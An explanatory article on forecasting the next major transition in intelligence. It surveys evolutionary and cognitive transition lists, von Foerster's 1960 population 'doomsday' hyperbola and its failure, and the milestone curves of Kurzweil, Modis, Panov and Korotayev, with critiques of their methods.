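# Forecasting the next major transition in intelligence from past transitions

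## What a transition in intelligence is, and how past ones become a forecast

A transition in intelligence is a lasting change in how minds or groups store, share or process information that lets them do things none could do before. The usual example is the origin of language. Many researchers add writing, printing or the computer, and some go back much further, to the first nervous systems or the first cells. Since at least the 1940s, researchers have used such lists to judge whether a comparable change lies ahead, when it will come and what it will be. Their lists include different events, and their answers depend heavily on which events they include.

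### The biologists' list

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out to explain why animals are more complex than single cells, and cells with a nucleus more complex than bacteria, even though natural selection gives no general reason for lineages to become more complex. They proposed that the increase came through a few events that changed how evolution works, above all how living things store information and pass it on. Biologists now call these events major evolutionary transitions, and the original list has eight.

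| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules inside compartments |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme |
| Cells without a nucleus (prokaryotes) | Cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations |
| Single-celled protists | Animals, plants and fungi |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-reproductive castes |
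| Primate societies | Human societies with language |

An event qualifies for the list if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that units that used to reproduce independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The mitochondrion, which supplies a cell with energy, descends from a free-living bacterium; most of its genes have since moved to the cell nucleus, and it can no longer reproduce by itself. Such mergers are fragile because a part can still gain by multiplying faster than its neighbours, so the larger unit lasts only where something checks that competition. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, gives the chromosome as an example, because genes on one chromosome replicate together and none of them can multiply faster than the rest.

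The second criterion is a new system of inheritance. Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, in which a system can pass on only a few types, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals that will ever live. Genes and language both reached unlimited heredity. He adds that nobody ever claimed every transition on the list has every feature, and he endorses biologist David Queller's quip that the theory is two books in one, the first about inheritance and the second about cooperation. His revised list drops sex as a separate entry, adds plastids (the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis), and still ends with language.

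Language is the last and most recent entry, and it qualifies mostly by the inheritance criterion. Syntax lets people combine a finite stock of words into more messages than they could ever utter, so much of what one generation learns can reach the next without any change in the genes. The case for language as a merger is weaker. Szathmáry points to large-scale cooperation among unrelated people who negotiate a division of labour, but those people still have children of their own. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuing controversy over whether human society is, or may become, a new level of organisation that dominates the individuals in it. Yohay Carmel has tested the idea by looking at the size of societies, the specialisation of their members and the members' inability to live apart. Societies have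 plainly grown larger and their members' work more specialised, but no reproductive caste has appeared. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, which discusses his test, adds that people may depend completely on a society without the society becoming something that reproduces.

The criteria don't rule out another transition after language. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* treats whether technology is now leading humans into one as an open question.

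### Definitions that start from minds

The biologists' list has only one human entry, but the Canadian psychologist Merlin Donald described three in his 1991 book *Origins of the Modern Mind*. According to his *Précis of Origins of the modern mind*, humans have passed through three cognitive transitions in the past two million years, and each brought a new way of representing reality and a new form of culture. The web summary *Merlin Donald* describes the starting point as an "episodic" mind, useful for remembering events that recur. In the first transition, Homo erectus acquired "mimetic" skill, the ability to represent knowledge through deliberate movement, such as by acting out how to strike a stone. Blackwell's synopsis of the book credits this skill with the success of Homo erectus for over a million years. In the second, spoken language brought "mythic" culture, in which people make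 sense of their world through stories. In the third, people moved part of their memory outside the head, into writing and other lasting symbols, which helped them develop the "theoretic" mind and its formal logic.

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein are wary of listing transitions by ability. They argue that people tend to pick the changes that strike them, particularly those that make humans unique. An ability such as language also poses a dilemma. If it helped the first individuals who had it, ordinary natural selection explains it, and calling it a "transition" adds nothing. If it helped only distant descendants, its origin remains a mystery, because natural selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits. Barron and colleagues therefore define a transition as a change in the organisation of the nervous system that alters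 which abilities a lineage can go on to evolve.

Barron and colleagues find five transitions. Jellyfish and hydras have a decentralised nerve net. Worms have a centralised system, with a brain that gathers information from the senses and sends out commands. In insects, signals also loop back from later stages of processing to earlier ones, so the trace of one stimulus can stay active long enough for the animal to connect it with the next. Vertebrates and cephalopods run many such loops in parallel. Humans can also represent and rearrange their own processing, which Barron and colleagues call reflection. They take no position on whether reflection required language or the reverse.

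Barron and colleagues suggest that each of these changes may have spread because it did an existing job with less energy. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a loop can use the same cells several times where a one-way network would need extra layers. At first, the change may have given the animals no new abilities. Barron and colleagues admit that this is speculative, since brains do not fossilise. They also insist that the series is cumulative but not progressive, because later architectures build on earlier ones, but a nematode worm survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal.

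Whether printing counts as a transition depends on the definition. If a transition is any lasting change that lets groups do what none could do before, printing is a strong candidate, because it put identical copies of a text into many hands and let scholars in distant towns check the same page. Under Barron and colleagues' definition, it cannot be a transition, because it did not change the nervous system. In Donald's scheme, it falls within the third stage, since writing had already moved memory outside the head and printing enlarged the store. Donald describes the individual mind in modern science as "a node in a larger networked structure supported by external memory", a structure that printing extended.

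Printing also fails Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's merger criterion, because readers and printers still have children as they did before. Whether it meets their inheritance criterion is debatable. One could argue that a press only copies messages that language already made possible, or that a large enough gain in the number and accuracy of copies creates a new system of inheritance. Both versions of their list end with language, which favours the first, stricter reading.

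### From a list to a forecast

Most forecasts of the next transition follow one recipe. The forecaster selects past events, finds something that repeats among them and carries it forward. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, retells what may be the earliest attempt to find such a pattern. In 1947 the French author François Meyer picked out four dates as upswings in human development: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each gap is roughly two-fifths of the one before. If the ratio holds, the next upswing falls around 2010 and all later ones crowd together before about 2180. That projection is simple arithmetic on Meyer's dates, and Roodman does not attribute it to him. (Meyer explained the acceleration by way of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which Roodman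 dismisses as pseudoscience.)

Four dates are very few to forecast from. Without 1100 CE, the remaining gaps of 3,950 and 2,300 years put the next upswing near the year 3090.

Definitions have the same effect on a larger scale. Eight transitions in about 3.5 billion years of evolution average one about every 440 million years. Barron and colleagues count five, which Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life* places within one billion years, or one every 200 million. Donald counts three in two million years, or one about every 700,000. These averages show how much the definition can change the answer before anyone fits a curve, though they shouldn't be treated as forecasts.

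A forecast may address whether another transition will come, when, or in what form, and evidence about one of these questions often doesn't bear on the others. Timelines usually assume that another transition will come. Meyer's ratio, for example, gives a next date regardless of what is happening in the world. In biology, however, Barron and colleagues say that transitions need not be inevitable. Szathmáry's table has a column for "limited transitions", such as lichens and the supercolonies of certain ants, which share the usual features of a major transition but never had a comparable effect on the tree of life. A list of only successful transitions omits such cases.

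Forecasters mostly predict when a transition will happen by fitting curves to data such as population or economic output. A curve can yield a year without showing what will happen in it. To predict what form the transition will take, forecasters more often use analogies. Comparing AI with the printing press, for example, may suggest who will gain and who will lose, but it doesn't give a date.

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one ahead. A forecaster takes the outside view by predicting from what happened in that class and leaving aside the details of the present case. For example, someone planning a tunnel might look up how late earlier tunnels were. The inside view works from the details of the case, such as the tunnel's rock samples and schedule. As Roodman reports, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that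 adding the outside view to the inside view makes predictions more accurate. The advice to combine them has since spread to project management and the forecasting of current affairs.

Roodman applies the contrast to the world economy. On the inside view, growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. Even the United Nations' high projection has population growth slowing from 1% to 0.7% a year by 2100, and output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. On the outside view, growth has sped up markedly at least twice in the last 10,000 years, with farming and then with industry, and hardly anyone foresaw either change.

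A forecaster can compare a tunnel project with many earlier tunnels, but human history has happened only once. Steady growth looks normal if the reference class is the last two centuries in the United States, while acceleration looks normal if it is the last ten millennia of the world economy. The outside view includes no rule for choosing between these reference classes. Roodman claims only that the outside view may add insight, and he does not presume that it should override other views.

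### Three growth curves

Forecasts based on a curve nearly always use one of three types, which are easiest to tell apart by their doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every ten years does so whatever its size, and it is still finite at every future date.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the curve reaches infinity at a fixed date, called the singularity date. This date is only a property of the curve. No population or economy can be infinite, so the curve must stop fitting before then. The long economic record has something like this shape. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year,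 doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas Roodman reckons that humanity's earliest doublings may have taken millennia. World population followed a similar path up to 1960, from which three researchers calculated a singularity date in November 2026.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve. Growth speeds up until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then slows as the quantity levels off below the ceiling. The doubling time lengthens throughout, slowly at first, and once the quantity passes the halfway point it can no longer double.

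The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential because the ceiling has hardly any effect yet. In the standard version, the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the quantity approaches the ceiling. The rate is 99% of its initial value at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10%, and half at the midpoint. If the data end at 1% of the ceiling, the doubling time looks constant because ordinary measurement error can hide the slowdown. The same data would also fit a curve with a ceiling ten times as high, or one with no ceiling.

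## The population equation that pointed to 13 November 2026

The singularity date of November 2026 comes from *Doomsday*, a short article in *Science* by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist, and all three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They based their population forecast on collective intelligence, arguing that people who communicate make each other more productive, so a larger population should grow faster.

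Most biologists assumed the opposite, that growth slows as numbers rise. In an environment of fixed size, more animals means more competition for food, so the population levels off along a logistic curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes behave roughly like this. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted the idea for species that communicate poorly and therefore compete with each other. But they argued that people can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. Each new member may make the coalition more capable. They cited the growth of societies, cities and mass communication as evidence, which illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

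### Why the equation reaches infinity

Let N be the number of people and *a* the growth rate per person, meaning births minus deaths. Then

dN/dt = aN

If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. If *a* falls steadily as N rises, growth is logistic. Von Foerster and colleagues made *a* rise with N instead, by setting it to a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to be found from data. This gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

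(Some later accounts write the exponent as 1 + k, which makes little difference because k turns out to be almost exactly 1.)

The case k = 1 is the easiest to solve. The equation becomes dN/dt = a₀N², so doubling the population doubles the growth rate per person and quadruples the number of people added each year. Dividing both sides by N² shows that the inverse of the population, 1/N, falls by the same amount, a₀, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero at a definite date, which the paper calls t₀. When 1/N is zero, N is infinite. For other values of k the same steps apply to N^(−1/k), and the solution is

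N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant that combines a₀ and k. Any positive value of k produces an infinity at a finite date, so even weak feedback from numbers to growth is enough.

With k close to 1, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the remaining time, but its formula yields 0.50.

### The fit and the record since

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and discarded any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with K = 179 billion and k = 0.990. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

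In 1960, 66.87 years remained until 13 November 2026. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion people. The table repeats this calculation for other years. Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) supplies the rounded actual figures for 1930 to 2011. The other actual figures come from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), in which the physicist Victor Yakovenko fitted new curves to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The entries for 1500 and 2020 are values of his fitted curves, and the one for 1500 is especially uncertain because nobody counted the world's population then.

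| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.36 | about 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1693 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 1930 | 1.93 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5 | 0.93 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 | 5.8 |

For decades after publication, the world had more people than the formula predicted. *Science* returned to the subject with James Serrin's "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?" in 1975 and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987 (both listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). The table shows the 1987 population about 7% above the curve, consistent with Umpleby's title. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still slightly ahead in 1994, near the halfway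 point between publication and doomsday, but the model no longer fitted once he added data up to 2010.

### When and why growth left the curve

Later accounts differ by decades on when population growth diverged from the equation. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to within a few years of the 1960 article. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes a crossover to a different pattern over the last six decades. Yakovenko dates the divergence to after 2000.

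Separating the growth rate from the size of the population resolves most of this disagreement. The milestones in the table imply that the population grew by about 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, while the formula required only 1.7%, so the population moved ahead of the formula. Between 1974 and 1987 growth slowed to 1.7% a year, while the formula required 2.1%, and the lead shrank. From 1987 to 2011 growth averaged 1.4% a year, against a required 3.8%. The growth rate had fallen below the required rate by the late 1970s, but the population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s, so someone who checked only the total would have missed the change for about twenty years.

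Population growth slowed because birth rates fell. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and the population grows quickly, then birth rates fall and growth slows. Researchers still disagree about how much national family-planning programmes contributed to the fall in births. The equation rested on the assumption that rising productivity would keep speeding up population growth, which stopped being true once birth rates fell.

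*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes the break as the end of a loop in which population growth drove technology and technology drove population growth, and argues that slower population growth cancelled the predicted singularity. The population figures show only that technology's effect on population growth weakened, not that larger populations had stopped producing more ideas. The failure of the population forecast therefore doesn't settle what happens when others fit the same equation to world output or to lists of milestones.

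### Yakovenko's four stages

Yakovenko's longer data set also casts doubt on the curve's fit to the distant past. He finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. Growth then sped up gradually, along a curve with a singularity date of 3130. Around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and from then until 2000 the population followed a hyperbola with a singularity date of 2030. After 2000 it fell below that hyperbola.

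The date of 2030 is close to the original 2026, but the hyperbola behind it covers only three centuries, whereas von Foerster and colleagues thought theirs covered two millennia. They claimed that Elizabeth I could have calculated doomsday to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. On Yakovenko's figures, someone using the data available in Elizabeth's reign would have predicted a date about eleven centuries too late, because the change that produced the modern hyperbola had not happened yet. The original curve also fails when extended far enough into the past. Von Foerster and colleagues themselves noted that it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, which is long before the universe existed.

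Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to industry and fossil fuels. He shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence about causes, since many things rose steeply over those centuries and more people burn more fuel. His derivation of the equation also differs from the 1960 one. He assumes that a stock of knowledge, technology and infrastructure raises population growth, and that this stock grows in proportion both to itself and to the number of people. Together, these assumptions also give a term in N². *Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983) also reports that population growth depends on the square of the population. Different mechanisms lead to the same equation, so a good fit can't show that communication caused the growth.

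The original margin of 5.5 years understates the uncertainty in the singularity date, because it measures only the scatter of the data around one chosen form of curve. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, obtained 2052, give or take ten years, which does not overlap with the original range. *Hominid evolution* (2010) puts the date near 2040, and the tutorial *End of the world in 2026?* suggests trying 2100 with k = 1.17, which also fits reasonably well. A later date with a higher k gives nearly the same curve for past population. Yakovenko narrows the choice by using data from after 2000. In his model, only a date near 2030 fits both the long rise and the recent slowdown.

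That model replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's choice of formula puts the peak in the year the hyperbola would have become infinite and makes the decline mirror the rise. His peak is only 2% above the 2023 population, so at growth of just under 1% a year, the population would pass it in two to three years. Yakovenko allows that the decline might come a decade or two later than 2030, which he considers a small error on the scale of human history.

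### Projection, forecast and headline

The article's subtitle has the number of people approaching infinity only if growth continues as it has for the past two thousand years. Demographers would call this a projection, a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold, rather than a forecast of what will happen. *Science* printed two batches of letters about the article in 1961, and in 1962 von Foerster and colleagues published another letter, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In the wider dispute, demographers worked from fertility and mortality and expected stability, while natural scientists stressed people's ability to enlarge their resources by communicating.

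In their 1960 article, von Foerster and colleagues went beyond a conditional forecast and wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". They had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". They counted about 100 generations in two millennia, or 20 years each, so three generations from 1960 end around 2020.

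"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 this would have meant roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The article mentions heavier taxes on larger families as one possible measure. It also mentions space travel, though the travellers could not be allowed back.

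Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the danger of accelerating growth. Other coverage gave the date without the condition attached to it. Science News published *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) two weeks after the original article appeared. More recently, the Argentine newspaper El Cronista credited the prediction to a Harvard specialist in the headline of *Una predicción de un especialista de Harvard asegura que el 2026 será*. It also described the growth as exponential, which would not have given a doomsday date.

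### Worthless, or a warning that growth had to change?

A planner using the formula in 1960 would have prepared for 27 billion people in 2020. Assuming a constant growth rate would have given a much better forecast. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, calculated that at the rate of the mid-1970s the population would grow from 4 billion to about 15 billion by 2050. The same rate gives nearly 9 billion for 2020, about an eighth too high. It also fits the years in which the hyperbola did well. Starting from 3 billion in 1960, it gives 4.9 billion for 1987, closer to the true 5 billion than the formula's 4.66 billion. The formula's good record up to the 1990s is therefore weak evidence that growth was still hyperbolic.

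Although the hyperbola failed as a long-range forecast, it correctly described an acceleration in population growth that lasted for centuries. Yakovenko finds this pattern from 1700 to 2000, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, which works from growth rates, finds that the hyperbola fits the first 290 years of the industrial era best. The rival logistic approach had already failed badly. According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*, the biologist Raymond Pearl used it to estimate a world limit of 2 billion, which the population had passed by 1930.

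Others read the date as a sign that the old pattern had to end. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) takes von Foerster's point to be that some fundamental change must be coming. Johansen and Sornette interpret their singularity as marking an abrupt transition to a new regime. Because the growth rate peaked around 1970, they suggest that the transition has already begun.

The formula eventually requires the population to grow faster than human biology allows. Even if nobody died, a population with 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, close to the highest national rates on record, would grow by only 5% a year. The formula requires more than that from 2007 onwards. Someone in 1960 could therefore have predicted with confidence that hyperbolic growth would end within about fifty years, whatever governments or parents did.

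But this conclusion needs very little evidence. No real quantity can follow a hyperbola all the way to its singularity date, so "a change is coming" would have been correct for any growing quantity fitted this way, whether the change was a famine, a nuclear war or a slow fall in family size. The timing was also imprecise, since the growth rate peaked more than fifty years before the 2026 date and about eighty years before Johansen and Sornette's. They point out that eighty years is only about 4% of the period they studied, but it is also about a human lifetime.

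*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) adds a mathematical reason to distrust the end of the curve. It derives the hyperbola as an approximation that holds only while the feedback from population to productivity is small, which is no longer true near the singularity. Including the full feedback would only make the population grow faster and reach infinity sooner. The equation has no term for people deciding to have fewer children, which is what stopped the hyperbolic growth. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended smaller families as a policy, and Yakovenko quotes a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that world fertility may already have dropped below the level that keeps a population constant.

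## Milestone timelines drawn by Kurzweil, Modis and Panov

In the early 2000s, several researchers drew curves like the population hyperbola through lists of major events. Their timelines run from the origin of life, or even the big bang, to the computer age, and the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades. Unlike a population, which people can at least roughly count, a list of milestones reflects somebody's judgment of what was important, so the curves depend heavily on how the compilers chose and dated their events.

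### Where the lists came from

Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland, began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics told him that the choice might be biased, so in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined 302 dates from thirteen lists. The astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, supplied 47 of the dates. Others came from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and a symposium at the University of California. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent a list without dates, which Modis dated himself. The thirteenth list was Modis's own, which he included partly because Sagan's was the only one of the other twelve that reached the twentieth century.

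To merge the lists, Modis plotted all 302 dates in a histogram whose time bins get wider further back in time. He chose the bins so that each contained a single cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical milestone". This produced 28 milestones, and each may cover several events. The one for 1900, for example, includes radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane.

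The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a separate list of "biospheric revolutions" in Moscow in November 2003. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow-based researcher of long-run social trends, compared Panov's list with Modis's. He reports that neither man knew of the other's work and that they had no source in common. Modis relied on Western works, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian.

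| Modis (years before 2000) | Panov |
|---|---|
| Big bang (15.5 billion) | |
| Milky Way, first stars (10 billion) | |
| Life on Earth (4 billion) | Life on Earth (4 billion years ago) |
| Cells with a nucleus, sex, oxygen (2 billion) | Oxygen crisis (1.5 billion) |
| Multicellular life (1 billion) | |
| Cambrian explosion, life on land (430 million) | Cambrian explosion (590–510 million) |
| First mammals, birds, dinosaurs (210 million) | Rise of reptiles (235 million) |
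| Flowering plants (about 135 million) | |
| Asteroid collision, first primates (55 million) | Rise of mammals (66 million) |
| First hominids (28.5 million) | Spread of apes (25–20 million) |
| First orangutan (16.5 million) | |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge (5.1 million) | First hominids (4.4 million) |
| Stone tools (2.2 million) | Stone tools (2–1.6 million) |
| *Homo sapiens* (555,000) | Fire, *Homo erectus* (700,000–600,000) |
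| Domestication of fire (325,000) | Standardised stone tools (400,000) |
| Human DNA types diverge (200,000) | |
| Modern humans, burial (106,000) | Neanderthal culture, burial (150,000–100,000) |
| Rock art (35,800) | Art, advanced hunting tools (40,000) |
| Techniques for starting fire (19,200) | |
| Farming (11,000) | Farming (12,000–9,000) |
| Wheel, writing (4,907) | Cities, states, writing (4000–3000 BCE) |
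| Democracy, Buddha (2,437) | Empires, Socrates, Buddha (800–500 BCE) |
| Zero, fall of Rome (1,440) | Fall of Rome, Middle Ages (400–630 CE) |
| Printing press, scientific method (539) | Printing, manufacture (1450–1550) |
| Steam engine, political revolutions (225) | Steam, telegraph (1830–1840) |
| Modern physics, radio, car (100) | |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor (50) | Information revolution (1950) |
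| Internet, human genome (5) | End of the Communist bloc (1991) |

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought such lists to a wide audience in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. By "singularity" he means a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expects it around 2045. His "Countdown to Singularity" charts plot how long ago each event happened against the time to the next event. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present. Kurzweil took the line as evidence that change will keep accelerating. Korotayev found the source of one chart obscure but traced another to Modis's list, with the big bang left out. According to Korotayev, Kurzweil never calculated a date from the line, so 2045 doesn't come from fitting the milestones.

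### Three curves through similar data

Modis wanted to track complexity, which nobody knows how to measure directly. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones are about equally important, which gives

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where ΔCᵢ is the complexity that milestone *i* adds, I is the shared importance, and ΔTᵢ is the gap to the next milestone. If I is 1, a gap of 50 years gives 0.02 and a gap of 5,000 years gives 0.0002. "Complexity" here is just the inverse of the gap, so a forecast that it will grow more slowly only means that milestones will come further apart. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, defends equal importance as a simplification, on the grounds that each milestone reshaped what came after it. That makes all of them important, but it gives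 no reason to think that fire and the Internet were equally so.

Modis fitted two curves to these values. He plotted them against milestone number instead of year, because on a time axis 15 billion years long all the recent milestones would fall in the same spot. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap between milestones is about 47% as long as the last. The other curve, the slope of a logistic, is nearly exponential at first, peaks at the logistic's midpoint and then falls symmetrically. Its best fit peaks at milestone 27.89, or about 1990, since the 27th milestone is in 1950 and the 28th in 1995.

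The data barely separated the two curves. Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential, neither low enough to reject the curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, concedes that the logistic's closer fit is a weak argument and puts more weight on what each curve implies. The exponential implies that milestones would arrive five days apart within 25 years. The logistic also has a strange implication. It starts at the big bang and is symmetrical, so Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes the same data as compatible with either the first half of a logistic or a run-up to a singularity.

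Kurzweil and Modis both call the accelerating curve exponential. It is exponential when plotted against the number of milestones, but hyperbolic when plotted against years. In Modis's version, the gaps between milestones after 1995 last 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Infinitely many such gaps add up to only about 25 years, so the series ends in the early 2020s.

Korotayev fitted the hyperbola directly. He converted each gap into a rate, *y*, the number of milestones per year, by dividing one by the length of the gap. His equation is

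y = C / (t* − t)

where *t* is the year, *t** is the singularity date and C is a constant. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, the best fit gave C = 2.054 and a singularity date of 2029. For Panov's list it gave 1.886 and 2027. Korotayev also let the time remaining carry an exponent, which came out at 1.003 and 1.01, close enough to 1 to leave out. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.999 for both lists. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, gives only 0.28 for a curve that is exponential in years.

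With C near 2, the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left until the singularity date. In 29 CE, 2,000 years before 2029, milestones came about once every thousand years. By 1829 they came once a century.

Korotayev fitted a curve that reaches infinity within a decade of his paper, but he reads that date as a turning point after which change slows, and doesn't expect an explosion of technology. His main reason is that world population, which had followed the same equation, began to diverge from it in the early 1970s, decades before its own singularity date. He believes that milestones also began to slow decades before their singularity date, and cites studies that find slowing growth in technology and the world economy. The argument from population is only an analogy, however, since falling birth rates don't show that inventions must become rarer too.

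### What happened to the forecasts

Modis's exponential curve put the three milestones after the Internet (1995) in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while his logistic curve put the next one in about 2033 and the one after that in 2078. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) found that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared, and saw this as confirmation that there was no need to expect a singularity. He suggested that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

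Five years later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as the milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years before the date from his earlier logistic fit. His new list has 14 entries, from the domestication of fire to AI, and draws on 128 dates. One of its sources is a set of 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. A new logistic fit puts the next milestone at 2050–2052 and the one after that at 2085–2092. He suggests that the first of these could be a combination of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

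Counting AI as a milestone weakens the result Modis reported in 2020. The exponential's first forecast date was 15 years too early, and the logistic's was ten years too late. The exponential still did far worse overall, because it required an endless stream of milestones by about 2022 and Modis counts only one. But the 2002 logistic also conflicts with his current dates, because the shortest gap it allows, at its peak, is about 38 years, and his milestones of 1995 and 2023 are 28 years apart. By his own formula, the Internet milestone added about a third more complexity than the old curve's maximum. Modis nevertheless calls the new results largely compatible with the old ones.

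In the 2025 list, the gaps between milestones from the Renaissance onwards are still shrinking, at 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. The last two shrank less steeply than the ones before, and the fitted curve extrapolates this into a future slowdown. The forecast of 2050–2052 therefore depends on the gaps starting to lengthen, which they haven't yet done.

Modis also judges his own forecasts, and his decisions about what to count as a milestone can change the result. In 2012 he recalled someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. His 2025 list combines social media and AI in one milestone dated 2023, although hundreds of millions of people were using social media by 2010. If he had dated social media separately, it might have counted as the milestone that the exponential predicted for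 2008.

Korotayev's hyperbola has the same problem. Extrapolated from 1995, it gives milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and a fourth in 2026. Korotayev expected the curve to fail before then, but anyone who wanted to defend it could probably find an event for each date.

### Why the line would be straight anyway

A more basic objection is that a list of this kind gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart almost regardless of what happened. For example, a list with one event from 10 billion years ago, one from 1 billion, one from 100 million, and so on would give a straight line.

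| Event (years ago) | Next event (years ago) | Gap (years) | Gap as share of time back to the earlier event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 billion | 9 billion | 90% |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 900 million | 90% |
| 100 million | 10 million | 90 million | 90% |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Each row is ten times closer to the present than the one above, and each gap is ten times shorter. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points form a perfectly straight line that leads to a singularity at the moment the person wrote the list. Any events with dates spaced this way would produce the same line.

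Real lists are less regular, but they can still produce a good fit. In the Modis–Kurzweil list, the gaps range from about a third to nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event and average 54%, so Korotayev's constant is near 2. A gap cannot exceed 100% of that time, because the next event has already happened. Very short gaps are rare because compilers merge events that are close together. The points therefore stay in a narrow band around the line while the dates span eight powers of ten. Even if each gap were a random share between 20% and 90%, R² would be about 0.99.

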